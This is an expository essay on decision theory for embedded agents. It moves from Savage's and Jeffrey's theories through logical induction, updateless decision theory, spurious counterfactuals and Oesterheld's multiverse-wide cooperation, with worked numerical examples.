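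Many of these acts are impossible. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to make a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. John can imagine this, but Savage's theory also requires him to rank it alongside the acts he could actually perform. In Gaifman and Liu's example, a traveller arrives at the airport to find her flight cancelled. In that state, no act could have the consequence "arrived by plane at noon". Savage's ranking also has to cover every other way of pairing states with consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not.

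The problem is worse for goals about the world. The woman in the earlier example wants her house to go to her nephew only if he is honest. If the consequence is "my nephew gets the house", its value depends on the state, which Savage's theory does not allow. Changing the consequence to "an honest nephew gets the house" fixes its value, but then no act could produce it in a state where he is dishonest.

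Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, far fewer than he assumed, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them. Every consequence that some act has a real chance of producing then gets a utility, and expected utility determines the ranking of all acts with finitely many possible consequences. They consider this sufficient because real decisions involve finitely many options and consequences.

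### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker worked out much of its mathematics. It has a single collection of propositions, which contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. The agent has a probability P(A) for each proposition and, if P(A) is greater than 0, a desirability V(A), which measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. For any incompatible A and B, these numbers must satisfy

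V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a picnic will take place in one of the three parks that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses to explain the rule. The agent gives Alder Park a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of 2, Buckeye Park 1/4 and 0, and Cedar Park 1/2 and −1. The desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" is then

(1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1.

She is certain that the picnic will be in Alder, Buckeye or Cedar Park, and the desirability of that proposition is 1/2 + 0 − 1/2 = 0, which is the neutral point. She wants a proposition to be true if its desirability is above 0, so she would be glad to hear that the picnic will not be in Cedar Park. The rule divides by P(A) + P(B) because being unlikely doesn't make a proposition less attractive. Alder Park would be just as nice even if she became almost certain that the picnic would be in Cedar Park.

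None of these propositions is a complete outcome. "Alder Park" doesn't specify the weather. Its desirability of 2 could be an average of 3 for a dry picnic there and −1 for a wet one, if she thinks a picnic there has a 3/4 chance of staying dry. She could divide each of these further, according to who comes or what there is to eat. In Bolker's version of the theory, she could go on forever, because every possible proposition follows from some more specific possible proposition. She doesn't need to finish, because the theory only requires the desirabilities she has at any stage to agree with one another by the averaging rule.

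She also doesn't have to rank impossibilities. If she is certain that a rotten egg cannot go into a good omelet, the proposition that one does has probability 0, and the theory does not assign it a desirability. Her own acts are propositions too ("I break the egg into the bowl"), so she can have beliefs about what she will do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the theory for embedded agents for both reasons. Some philosophers dislike the second feature; Isaac Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, argued that an agent's probabilities for her own acts make no sense. The theory does not by itself include a rule for choosing. An evidential decision theorist picks the act with the highest desirability, while a causal decision theorist can use the same propositions with a different rule.

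Desirability depends on belief, so V alone does not show what an agent's goal is. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone cares only about being free from pain and being admired. The desirability of being in pain and admired is 1, and that of being in pain and not admired is −5. If she thinks that people in pain have a 10% chance of being admired, being in pain has a desirability of 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4. If she comes to think the chance is 90%, it rises to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, though what she ultimately wants has not changed. The desirabilities of propositions that settle both pain and admiration reflect her goal, since no further detail matters to her. If an agent always cared about some further detail, no proposition would be specific enough to separate her goal from her beliefs in this way.

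### Two agents with one ranking

Savage's axioms give the agent a single probability function. Jeffrey's theory loses this uniqueness by doing without impossible acts, so two agents with different probabilities can rank every proposition in the same order. In the table, P and V belong to the agent from the picnic example, and P′ and V′ belong to someone else.

| Where the picnic is | P | V | P′ | V′ |
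|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Buckeye | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Cedar | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| Alder or Buckeye | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Alder or Cedar | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Buckeye or Cedar | 3/4 | −2/3 | 1/2 | −1 |

Both agents satisfy the averaging rule, and both put Alder at the top, "Alder or Buckeye" next and Cedar at the bottom. Yet one of them thinks Cedar is the most likely place for the picnic and the other thinks Alder is. The general recipe, for an agent whose neutral point is 0, is

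P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A)),

with c = 1/2 in this case. It works for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(A) above 0 for every proposition. If the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 will do, and her ranking then determines her probabilities after all.

Savage avoids this by offering the same prize on different events. Suppose an agent can win a day at the beach by betting correctly on where a picnic will be. If she would rather bet on Cedar than on Alder, she thinks Cedar is more likely. Jeffrey's agent may have no such bet to consider, because the day at the beach would have to depend on where the picnic is, and she may be sure that it doesn't.

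*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this as a formal version of the familiar problem that people's behaviour does not settle what they believe and want. How serious the problem is depends on what probabilities and desirabilities are taken to be. According to *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014), the usual reading of both Savage and Jeffrey is that probabilities and desirabilities are mathematical constructions out of preferences. On that reading, there may be no fact about which column of the table is right. Easwaran would rather start with beliefs and utilities and derive preferences from them. The picnickers would then really disagree about where the picnic will be, even though their rankings do not reveal it.

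### Ranking programs

Jeffrey's theory still treats two descriptions of the same possibility as one proposition. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, allow an agent to treat them differently. Their agent ranks programs, strings of symbols such as "if the broker recommends IBM, then buy IBM, else do nothing". It ranks them as programs to follow, which is different from caring whether some program runs. They prove that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, one can find a set of states, a set of outcomes, a way of reading each program as a function from states to outcomes, a probability function and a utility function that together reproduce the ranking. The modeller can therefore derive the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences instead of choosing them in advance, though usually more than one choice of them will fit.

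Programs cannot always be mixed in proportions as lotteries can, so Blume and colleagues replace the independence axiom with a condition called cancellation. Suppose an agent prefers drinking tea in all weather to drinking tea in the rain and coffee in the sun. Cancellation then requires her to like drinking coffee in the rain and tea in the sun at least as much as drinking coffee in all weather. The two plans in each comparison differ only in what she drinks in the sun, and in the first comparison she preferred the plan with tea.

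The theory can describe the choices people made in a 1982 medical experiment. Researchers asked them to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told some people that, of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. They told others the same facts in terms of deaths, so that 10 surgical patients die from the operation, 32 within a year and 66 within five. Radiation was chosen by 18% of those who read about survivors and 44% of those who read about deaths.

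In Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are the same event, so an agent whose preferences fit either theory can't choose differently depending on which description she is given. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, each sentence is a separate test that a program can perform. An agent has a "theory", the set of tests she takes to be true in every state. If it doesn't include the sentence that 90 live exactly when 10 die, she can satisfy all the axioms and still change her choice with the wording.

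This makes the theory very permissive, much as freely redescribing outcomes does for von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Blume and colleagues accept this because they would rather start with a flexible framework and add axioms that an experiment could refute than define rationality as agreement with the experimenter. They also allow preferences to be incomplete, since people often cannot compare two complicated options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey allowed gaps in an agent's preferences too, requiring only that she could fill them without becoming incoherent.

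### A button that matters only if someone pushes it

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to argue that an agent's goal need not be a function of complete worlds. Demski calls the opposing view "reductive utility". On this view, a world is a full physical description of the universe, and a computable utility function gives each world a number. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski proposes that the agent instead assign values directly to the events it can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from its experience.

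The difference matters when an agent learns new physics. Suppose a diamond maximiser gives "there is a diamond here" a desirability of 10, then discovers that 1% of diamonds contain an unusual kind of carbon. If x is the desirability of an ordinary diamond and y that of an unusual one, the averaging rule requires 0.99x + 0.01y = 10, but it does not determine x and y individually. The agent might set both at 10, or it might decide that unusual diamonds are terrible, with y = −1000 and x ≈ 20.2. De Blanc's method cannot produce the second result because it only averages old utilities.

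Demski's main example is a utility function that no program can compute. An agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. Its history is an infinite string with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program that computed the utility of every such string would have to print something close to −10 after reading some finite number n of zeros from the all-zero string. It would then print the same thing for the string with n zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10.

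The agent doesn't need this program if it has a probability for the event "I push the button someday". Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on day 1, 1/8 to pushing it on day 2, and so on. After n days without a push, the probability that it ever pushes the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. These numbers are easy to compute. Since pushing the button is worth 10, the agent should push it immediately.

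In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that a utility function on microscopic physics is a bad idea but doubts that Jeffrey's theory solves the problem. Someone would still have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and then prove that the resulting agent does well. She also thinks an agent can keep its utility function if the function uses a suitable ontology, and offers infra-Bayesian physicalism as an example.

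Her more specific objection to the button example is that Demski's agent could calculate its expected utility only because its beliefs were so simple. Suppose that, before day 1, someone picks a computer program at random by flipping a coin for each bit, and that the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of any finite stretch of days is computable, because checking which short programs halt within n steps takes a finite amount of work. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant Ω and is not computable. The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is therefore not computable either.

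Kosoy also asks whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how little we understand computable ones. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement rules out the button goal and similar goals. Demski has since acknowledged that he conflated separate points. An agent can assign values directly to events even if no computable function on worlds would give the same values.

### Which god am I?

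Even a complete list of true propositions may leave out something an agent cares about. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis imagines two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows exactly which possible world he lives in, and so knows every proposition that is true there, but doesn't know which of the two gods he is.

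Suppose both gods also know that a rockfall will injure the god on the tallest mountain tonight, and that each cares only about his own safety. Each would be relieved to learn that he lives on the coldest mountain. Yet he already knows every true proposition, so what he would learn is not a proposition. If hopes are about propositions, he also can't hope that he lives there, because he already knows that he is in the world he hopes for.

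Lewis concludes that the objects of belief and desire are properties. The god wants to have the property of living on the coldest mountain. Ordinary propositions fit into this scheme, because wanting it to rain in Paris is wanting to have the property of living in a world where it rains in Paris. A property corresponds to a set of pairs, each made up of a world and an individual in it. A proposition corresponds to a set that, for each world, includes either everyone in it or no one.

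Jeffrey's rule also works for properties. If the god gives a probability of 1/2 each to living on the tallest mountain and living on the coldest, and the first has a desirability of −10 and the second a desirability of 0, then being one of the two gods has a desirability of −5. He wants to live on the coldest mountain because 0 is greater than −5.

A god could know that Ada, and not Bea, lives on the tallest mountain and still not know that he is Ada. So missing a proposition like this one would not explain why a god doesn't know which one he is.

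Demski is willing to let defenders of reductive utility add facts about where the agent is to the facts about the universe, so he does not count such cases against it. Many goals don't need these extra facts. For example, a god who wanted no god to get hurt would gain nothing from learning which god he is.

The problem is easy to miss in the standard model, because the observations xₜ always belong to the agent whose goal the modeller is describing. An embedded agent has no label marking it as that agent. Suppose two robots in a room run the same program and have had the same experiences. If one wants its own battery to last, its goal is about whichever robot it is, and a full description of the room would not tell it which battery to protect.

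### Wanting a theorem to be true

Jeffrey's theory cannot represent a mathematician who wants there to be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. In his algebra, logically equivalent propositions are the same proposition. If the claim about primes follows logically from the axioms she accepts, it is the same proposition as "it will rain or it won't", and its desirability is 0. If the axioms refute it, its probability is 0 and it has no desirability. Either way, she cannot want it to be true. She also cannot want one theorem to be true and be indifferent to another.

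Savage's theory has the same limit. As Gaifman and Liu note, he says his ideal agent would know the answer to every decidable mathematical question. Blume and colleagues could make each mathematical claim a separate test, so an agent could be unsure of one and want another. But an agent working on a proof also needs to know how confident to be before she finishes, and how her confidence should change as she works.

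In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Levine describes it as a market in mathematical sentences. On day n, each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits by trading sentences.

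Suppose a simple program writes down one sentence a day, always a theorem whose proof takes years to find. If the price of the day's sentence kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy it at that price, wait for the proof, collect 1 and start again. Each round would earn at least 0.1, so the trader's profits would grow without limit. The condition rules out such profits, so prices must come to reflect the fact that the program writes only theorems. As the days go by, the price of each day's sentence approaches 1, even though the deductive process is still years away from proving it.

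With such prices, the mathematician's wish makes sense. Suppose the claim about primes has a price of 0.9, and she values its truth at 1 and its falsity at 0. The averaging rule then puts the neutral point at 0.9. She wants the claim to be true because its truth is worth more to her than the neutral point. A sentence about a distant digit of π might have a price of 0.5 and no bearing on the primes. It is worth 0.9 to her whether it is true or false, so she is indifferent to it. If someone proves the claim about primes, its price and the neutral point will both approach 1, and her desire for it to be true will disappear.

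Demski suggests replacing the utility function with a quantity that a logical inductor estimates, just as it estimates the truth of a sentence. Someone still has to set the goal by deciding that the claim about primes is worth 1 if true and 0 if false. If the claim is a theorem, no possible world corresponds to the 0.

The guarantees also concern only the long run. A logical inductor's prices can be bad for any finite number of days, and they may never become accurate for claims that deduction can't settle, such as whether certain programs run forever. Demski points out that, as a result, an agent that uses logical induction may put off pushing the button every day if delay brings some real benefit, yet remain confident that it will push it eventually. No finite number of days without a push contradicts that belief, so the agent can stay coherent and never push the button.

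## Goals about programs and mathematical structures

A mathematician may want there to be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but can do nothing to make it true. Other mathematical facts do depend on what an agent decides. Suppose a program contains an exact copy of a chess player's decision procedure, uses it to choose a move in a position, and prints the move. The program's output is a mathematical fact, just as the distribution of primes is, but it is hard to deny that the player influences it. Wei Dai based a decision theory on such facts in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). In his theory, an agent's goals are about how programs run, and the agent influences a program through the logical consequences of its own output.

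### Choosing an output

Dai describes the choice from the position of an agent's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and receives a string X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. It must return a string Y, the agent's decision.

If S returns Y on input X, then any program that runs S on X will continue with Y, and someone who knows the program can trace what happens next. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The logical consequences extend to programs that don't contain S. For example, a program may contain a differently written procedure S′ that always gives the same output as S, so if S returns Y, S′ does too. The connection can also be looser, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output.

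The designer gives S a list of programs ⟨P₁, P₂, P₃, …⟩ to care about. Let Eᵢ be the execution history of program Pᵢ, a complete record of how it runs. The utility function U assigns a number to each combination of histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩. For every possible output Y, S estimates the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the expected utility of Y is

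EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

and S returns the Y for which this is highest.

These probabilities do not come from chance, because the code of each program already determines its history. They represent logical uncertainty: S usually cannot run the programs to the end, so it has to estimate what they do. Dai leaves the estimates to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and says that building one is an open problem. (Logical induction, which came seven years later, could do part of the job.)

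Goals about the physical world fit into this scheme because Dai treats the universe as a program, or more generally as a mathematical object, with S embedded in it. An agent that wants a lamp to be on wants the execution history of this program to include a lit lamp. If the agent does not know which program its universe corresponds to, its utility function has to cover every candidate program.

Dai then suggests that a general decision theory should by default let an agent have preferences about all mathematical structures. He gives two reasons. One is that nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, though Dai does not claim that this is true. The other is that people might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. Since some structures are not computable,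 a list of programs is no longer enough, and Dai suggests defining utility over combinations of sentences in formal set theory. Such a combination could state that there are infinitely many of the mathematician's prime pairs and that the people in a certain simulated city are happy.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The agent has $100, knows all of this, and sees the coin land heads.

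Dai writes the problem as a program that takes the result of the flip as its input. Given heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S pays. Given tails, it runs the predictor on S and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. The agent's utility is its average final balance over the two runs. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows.

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
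|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So S should pay. If the predictor is right only with probability q, paying is worth 50 + 5,000q and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000q, so S should still pay whenever q is above 0.505.

An agent that updated its beliefs in the usual way would refuse, because after seeing heads it would give the tails run a probability of 0 and compare only a balance of $0 with one of $100. Dai's agent skips this update, which is why his approach came to be called updateless decision theory. Its utility function still includes the run in which the coin landed tails, and its output on "heads" still affects that run through the predictor. The gambler from the beginning, who cares how people fare in the world where the coin landed the other way, may therefore be able to help them.

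Skipping the update does not mean ignoring evidence. In another of Dai's examples, S predicts the colours of balls drawn one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. It states a probability p that the next ball is red, and scores log p if the ball is red and log(1 − p) if it is white. Its utility is its average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Suppose it has seen two red balls. Orders that begin differently never run S on the input "red, red", so its output on this input cannot change their scores, and it can leave them out of the calculation. In 3/8 of the remaining orders the third ball is red. S therefore maximises

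(3/8) log p + (5/8) log(1 − p)

and the best choice is p = 3/8. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, but S has reached it without changing the weight of any program.

The original version of the theory has a flaw, because it chooses one output at a time. Suppose a program runs S on the input "red" and again on the input "green", and the utility is 10 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. When S receives "red", it has to guess what it would return for "green", and it may guess badly both times. In Dai's later version, which McAllister also sets out, S compares whole mappings f from inputs to outputs:

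EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

S finds the best mapping and applies it to the input it has received. If S always breaks ties the same way, both runs will choose the same mapping, such as "left" for red and "right" for green, and the utility will be 10.

### Influencing a fixed fact

A program that takes no input has only one possible result, which its code determines. The decision algorithm S is also fixed code. So it may seem that the agent has nothing left to decide, and that wanting a program to run well is as pointless as wanting a theorem to be true.

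Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replies with an agent that could be written in any programming language. It has access to the source code of two programs. One, agent(), is the agent itself. The other, world(), runs agent() and returns a utility. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing $1,000. Call taking one box action 1 and taking both action 2. The agent searches through all proofs up to a certain length for statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u", and then takes the action with the largest u it has found. In this case it proves that

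agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

and takes one box.

Since the agent takes one box, "agent() = 2" is false, and in logic a false premise implies everything. Slepnev explains that this does no harm because the agent cannot derive a contradiction from "agent() = 2". If it could, it could also prove that taking both boxes leads to a utility of a trillion, so it would take both boxes. The premise would then be true, and a true premise cannot imply a contradiction if arithmetic is consistent. The agent therefore never discovers that one of its options is impossible, even though it is deterministic and knows its own source code.

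*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) uses this agent to answer the objection. The code of world() determines its result, but the agent does not know that result in advance. It usually cannot prove statements about its own decision either, such as "agent() = 1", but it can make them true. Once it has proved that taking one box implies a result of 1,000,000, it determines the result by taking one box. The result is a fixed fact that depends on another fixed fact, which is what the agent decides after comparing its options.

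Nesov also argues that the description of a problem need not say where the agent has influence. In one of his variants of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a program agent2() that gives the same output as agent() but has entirely different code. Someone who looked only for places where world() runs agent() would wrongly conclude that the agent cannot affect what is in the closed box. The agent has to work out what depends on its decision, which may include things nowhere near it. Nesov calls this kind of influence "ambient control".

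In Dai's theory, each of the two identical robots in *Embedded Agency* should choose as though it controlled both, because there is only one output to choose.

### Spurious counterfactuals

Slepnev's argument relies on the agent searching all the proofs within its limit and taking the largest utility it finds. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers a less thorough agent that can take $5 or $10. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, checks whether arithmetic proves that the action leads to that utility, and stops at the first one for which it finds a proof. Suppose it starts with 5 for the $5 action and 0 for the $10 action.

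The trouble comes from Löb's theorem. If arithmetic proves the statement "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then arithmetic also proves φ. Let φ be "the agent takes the $5".

1. Suppose φ is provable. Then it is also provable that the agent does not take the $10.
2. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is then provable too, because its premise is provably false.
3. The agent asks about 0 first when it considers the $10, so it gets a yes and stops. For the $5 it finds the correct utility, 5.
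4. Because 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5. So if φ is provable, φ is true.

Arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and the agent takes the $5. Everything it proves here is true, including "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", which is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Statements like this are called spurious counterfactuals.

If the agent had begun with 10 for both actions, the argument would have failed at step 3, and the agent would have taken the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a designer who knows only which actions and utilities are possible, starting with the highest utility for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result. Nesov had already proposed a similar repair. The agent first checks whether arithmetic proves that it will not take some action, and if so, immediately takes that action.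 As long as arithmetic proves nothing false, no such proof can exist, because the agent would take the action and make the proof's conclusion false. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen finds it unsatisfying because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself and might delete the rule if it had the chance. The rule also does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

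An agent can also run into the problem by accident. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) considers a world in which the utility of the better action takes a long calculation to work out. A sound comparison of the two actions must include that calculation, but a spurious proof favouring the worse action can omit it. An agent that considers short proofs first may therefore choose the worse action.

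The same danger arises with probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagines a world that gives a utility of 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to action 1 implying a utility of 1 and action 2 implying a utility of 5. The agent takes action 2, and both implications are true. So an accurate mathematical intuition can still lead the agent to a bad choice.

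In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the misleading implication has a false premise that the agent cannot prove false. Action 1 is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 is worth 5. The agent takes action 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. If the agent did take action 1, this could be proved in arithmetic by tracing the agent's code. Arithmetic would then also prove that the utility is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. So arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, and the agent takes action 2. Yet nearly all mathematicians believe that arithmetic is consistent, which suggests that action 1 would have been worth 10. The post favors this intuition over the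 proved implication.

None of these proposals includes a general account of what would be true if a fixed procedure had produced a different output. In simple cases the answer is clear, and Dai's theory leads to sensible decisions. In harder cases the theory is incomplete, because it relies on the agent's mathematical intuition to identify correctly what depends on the agent's decision.

### Caring without influence

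An agent that cares about all of mathematics can influence very little of it. According to Dai, the agent can optimise a part of mathematics only if that part depends logically on its decisions and the agent can reason or form intuitions about it.

The primes and the digits of π do not depend on an agent's decision. Neither does a universe in which nothing runs, predicts or resembles that agent's decision procedure. The agent may care a great deal about the people in that universe, but nothing it does will change how well off they are.

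Other structures depend on the decision in ways the agent cannot work out. Suppose a program scrambles the agent's output with a cryptographic function and uses the result to select one of a million simulated universes. The agent's choice then makes an enormous difference, but an agent that cannot predict which output selects which universe has no reason to prefer one output to another.

A program can matter to an agent's decision even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose an agent cares about two programs, each of which simulates a village, and its utility is the amount of food in whichever village has less. It can affect only the first village. One output would certainly give that village 4 units of food. Another would give it either 10 units or none, and the agent considers these equally likely. If the second village has 2 units, the certain option has a utility of 2 and the risky one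 an expected utility of 1. If the second village has 10 units, the certain option has a utility of 4 and the risky one an expected utility of 5. So the agent should take the risk only if it thinks the second village has plenty of food.

### Probabilities or degrees of caring

The agent with the two villages cannot evaluate each program separately. If an agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, its utility function has a simpler form:

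U(E) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Eᵢ)

Each program has a utility function uᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Dai calls the weights a probability distribution on the programs. But if Tegmark's hypothesis is true, no program is more real than another, so it is hard to say what the weights are probabilities of. They could instead measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each program.

Suppose the weights are probabilities, so that one of the programs is the real universe and wᵢ is the agent's probability that it is Pᵢ. Weights can then be more or less reasonable. Two agents with different weights disagree about what the world is like, and evidence might show which was closer to the truth. The difficulty is that an updateless agent keeps using its original weights after it has seen the evidence. In counterfactual mugging, it gives up $100 for the sake of a run that it knows did not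 happen. A defender can say that paying was the best policy before the coin was flipped, but this may not persuade someone who cares only about what really happens and has already seen heads.

If the weights are degrees of caring, paying is much easier to understand. The agent gives up something in one place to bring about a larger benefit in another place it also cares about. The drawback of this interpretation is that no evidence bears on the weights. For example, an agent might give nearly all the weight to programs in which dice have behaved normally until today but land on six from now on. It would then bet everything it owned on a six. This agent would have an absurd belief if the weights were probabilities, but if they are degrees of caring it merely has unusual concerns, and anyone who agrees with Hume about basic desires would have to say that it makes no mistake.

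The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many programs. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out a further difficulty: if every possible world exists, everything that can happen will happen in some world regardless of what anyone does, so no action seems better than another. Unequal weights can avoid this problem. Suppose an agent in program P can save a child, and program Q is the same as P except that extra code reverses the agent's action. If P and Q count equally, saving the child in P means failing to save the child in Q. If programs are weighted as in AIXI and the extra code is 20 bits long, Q counts only about a millionth as much as P, so the agent should save the child.

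Giving more weight to shorter programs is a familiar principle of reasoning if the weight is the probability that a universe is real. It is much stranger if the weight is how much an agent cares about that universe, since a child does not seem to matter less because the laws of her universe take longer to write down.

An agent's choices depend only on the products wᵢuᵢ, so they cannot settle which interpretation is right. An agent that gives two programs weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and counts every happy person as 1 will make the same choices as an agent that gives both programs a weight of 0.5 but counts a happy person as 1.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Oesterheld raises a similar doubt about people who ignore the other worlds of quantum mechanics because the idea seems absurd. They may not believe in those worlds, or they may not care about them, and he is not sure there is a clear operational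 difference when the belief makes no testable prediction.

The probabilities supplied by the mathematical intuition M cannot be reinterpreted in this way, because they concern how a given program runs, and running the program for longer can show that they were wrong.

### From human preferences to programs

Nobody's preferences are already in the form Dai's theory requires. He says that translating people's preferences about the world into preferences about programs is a major open problem. He later describes the most general version of this problem as mapping fuzzy human preferences onto the structures of mathematical objects.

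Part of this is the ontology identification problem again. An execution history is a record of a computer's internal states, and nothing in it is marked as a person or a diamond. The diamond maximiser's designers had to identify diamond in one new theory of physics, but an agent with Dai's default domain would need a way to identify it in every possible physics, including those of universes that contain nothing much like an atom.

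Ordinary preferences don't obviously settle some of these questions. For example, one program might simulate a city once, and another might simulate the same city twice in parallel. Someone who wants the people in the city to be happy has probably never considered whether the second program counts double. Few people have an opinion about how the weight of a universe should depend on the length of its laws.

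A commenter on Dai's post sees a more practical obstacle. Computers can solve problems far too difficult for a human mind, but only if someone can first state the problem. People act on their preferences without being able to state them in full, so no programmer could simply enter them into a machine.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids some of these difficulties by having the agent care only about computations that the physical universe runs. Dai's agent can also care how a program would run even if nothing ever runs it.

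### Cooperation across universes

Oesterheld's main argument concerns other universes, or regions of this one too far away for any signal to reach us, and it does not require every mathematical structure to exist. He begins with a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people, who each care only about their own money, must choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. Anyone who cooperates earns $2 for each of the others, and anyone who defects earns $5 for themselves. Each person gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects.

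Now suppose the players know that they think alike about such problems. A player who cooperates then has reason to expect more cooperation from the others. If her cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by d, she gives up $5 but can expect an extra $38d from them. Cooperating is better if d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". When he tried a version of the game on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

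To extend this reasoning to distant civilisations, Oesterheld needs several premises:

- The universe, or a collection of universes, contains a very large number of agents. An infinitely large universe would be enough.
- Some of them reason about these decisions in the way we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
- Their goals differ from ours, and both we and they care about what happens far away.
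- We can sometimes help with their goals at little cost to our own, and can make a reasonable guess about what those goals are.
- A rational agent takes account of what its choice indicates about other agents, as well as what its choice causes.

In Oesterheld's example, a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She could reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a society full of art, science and friendship, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value those things. Far away, someone who cares about art may face the opposite choice, in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, the woman's generosity is evidence that the art lover will be generous too, and preventing suffering there is worth far more to her than what she gives up. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise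 the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. The agents she helps need not be able to help her, because others who face similar choices can do so.

The premise about caring is essential. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so nothing anyone does here could make things better by their standards. He also imagines brilliant mathematicians who want interesting theorems to be known somewhere in the multiverse. Their goal concerns knowledge rather than mathematical truth itself, so a proof found on Earth could in principle help them, but they would probably have found it already.

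The weakest premise may be the one about similar reasoning. An exact copy of an agent will make the same choice in the same situation, but an agent with different goals runs a different decision procedure. Oesterheld thinks that the decision whether to cooperate can still be correlated. The correlation with any one agent may be small, but he expects the combined effect to be large if there are enough of them. He does not think the argument has much force between people on Earth, where there are far fewer agents and people usually have better evidence about what others will do. (The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, now calls the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Its *Overview* lists work up to 2025 but says that the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.)

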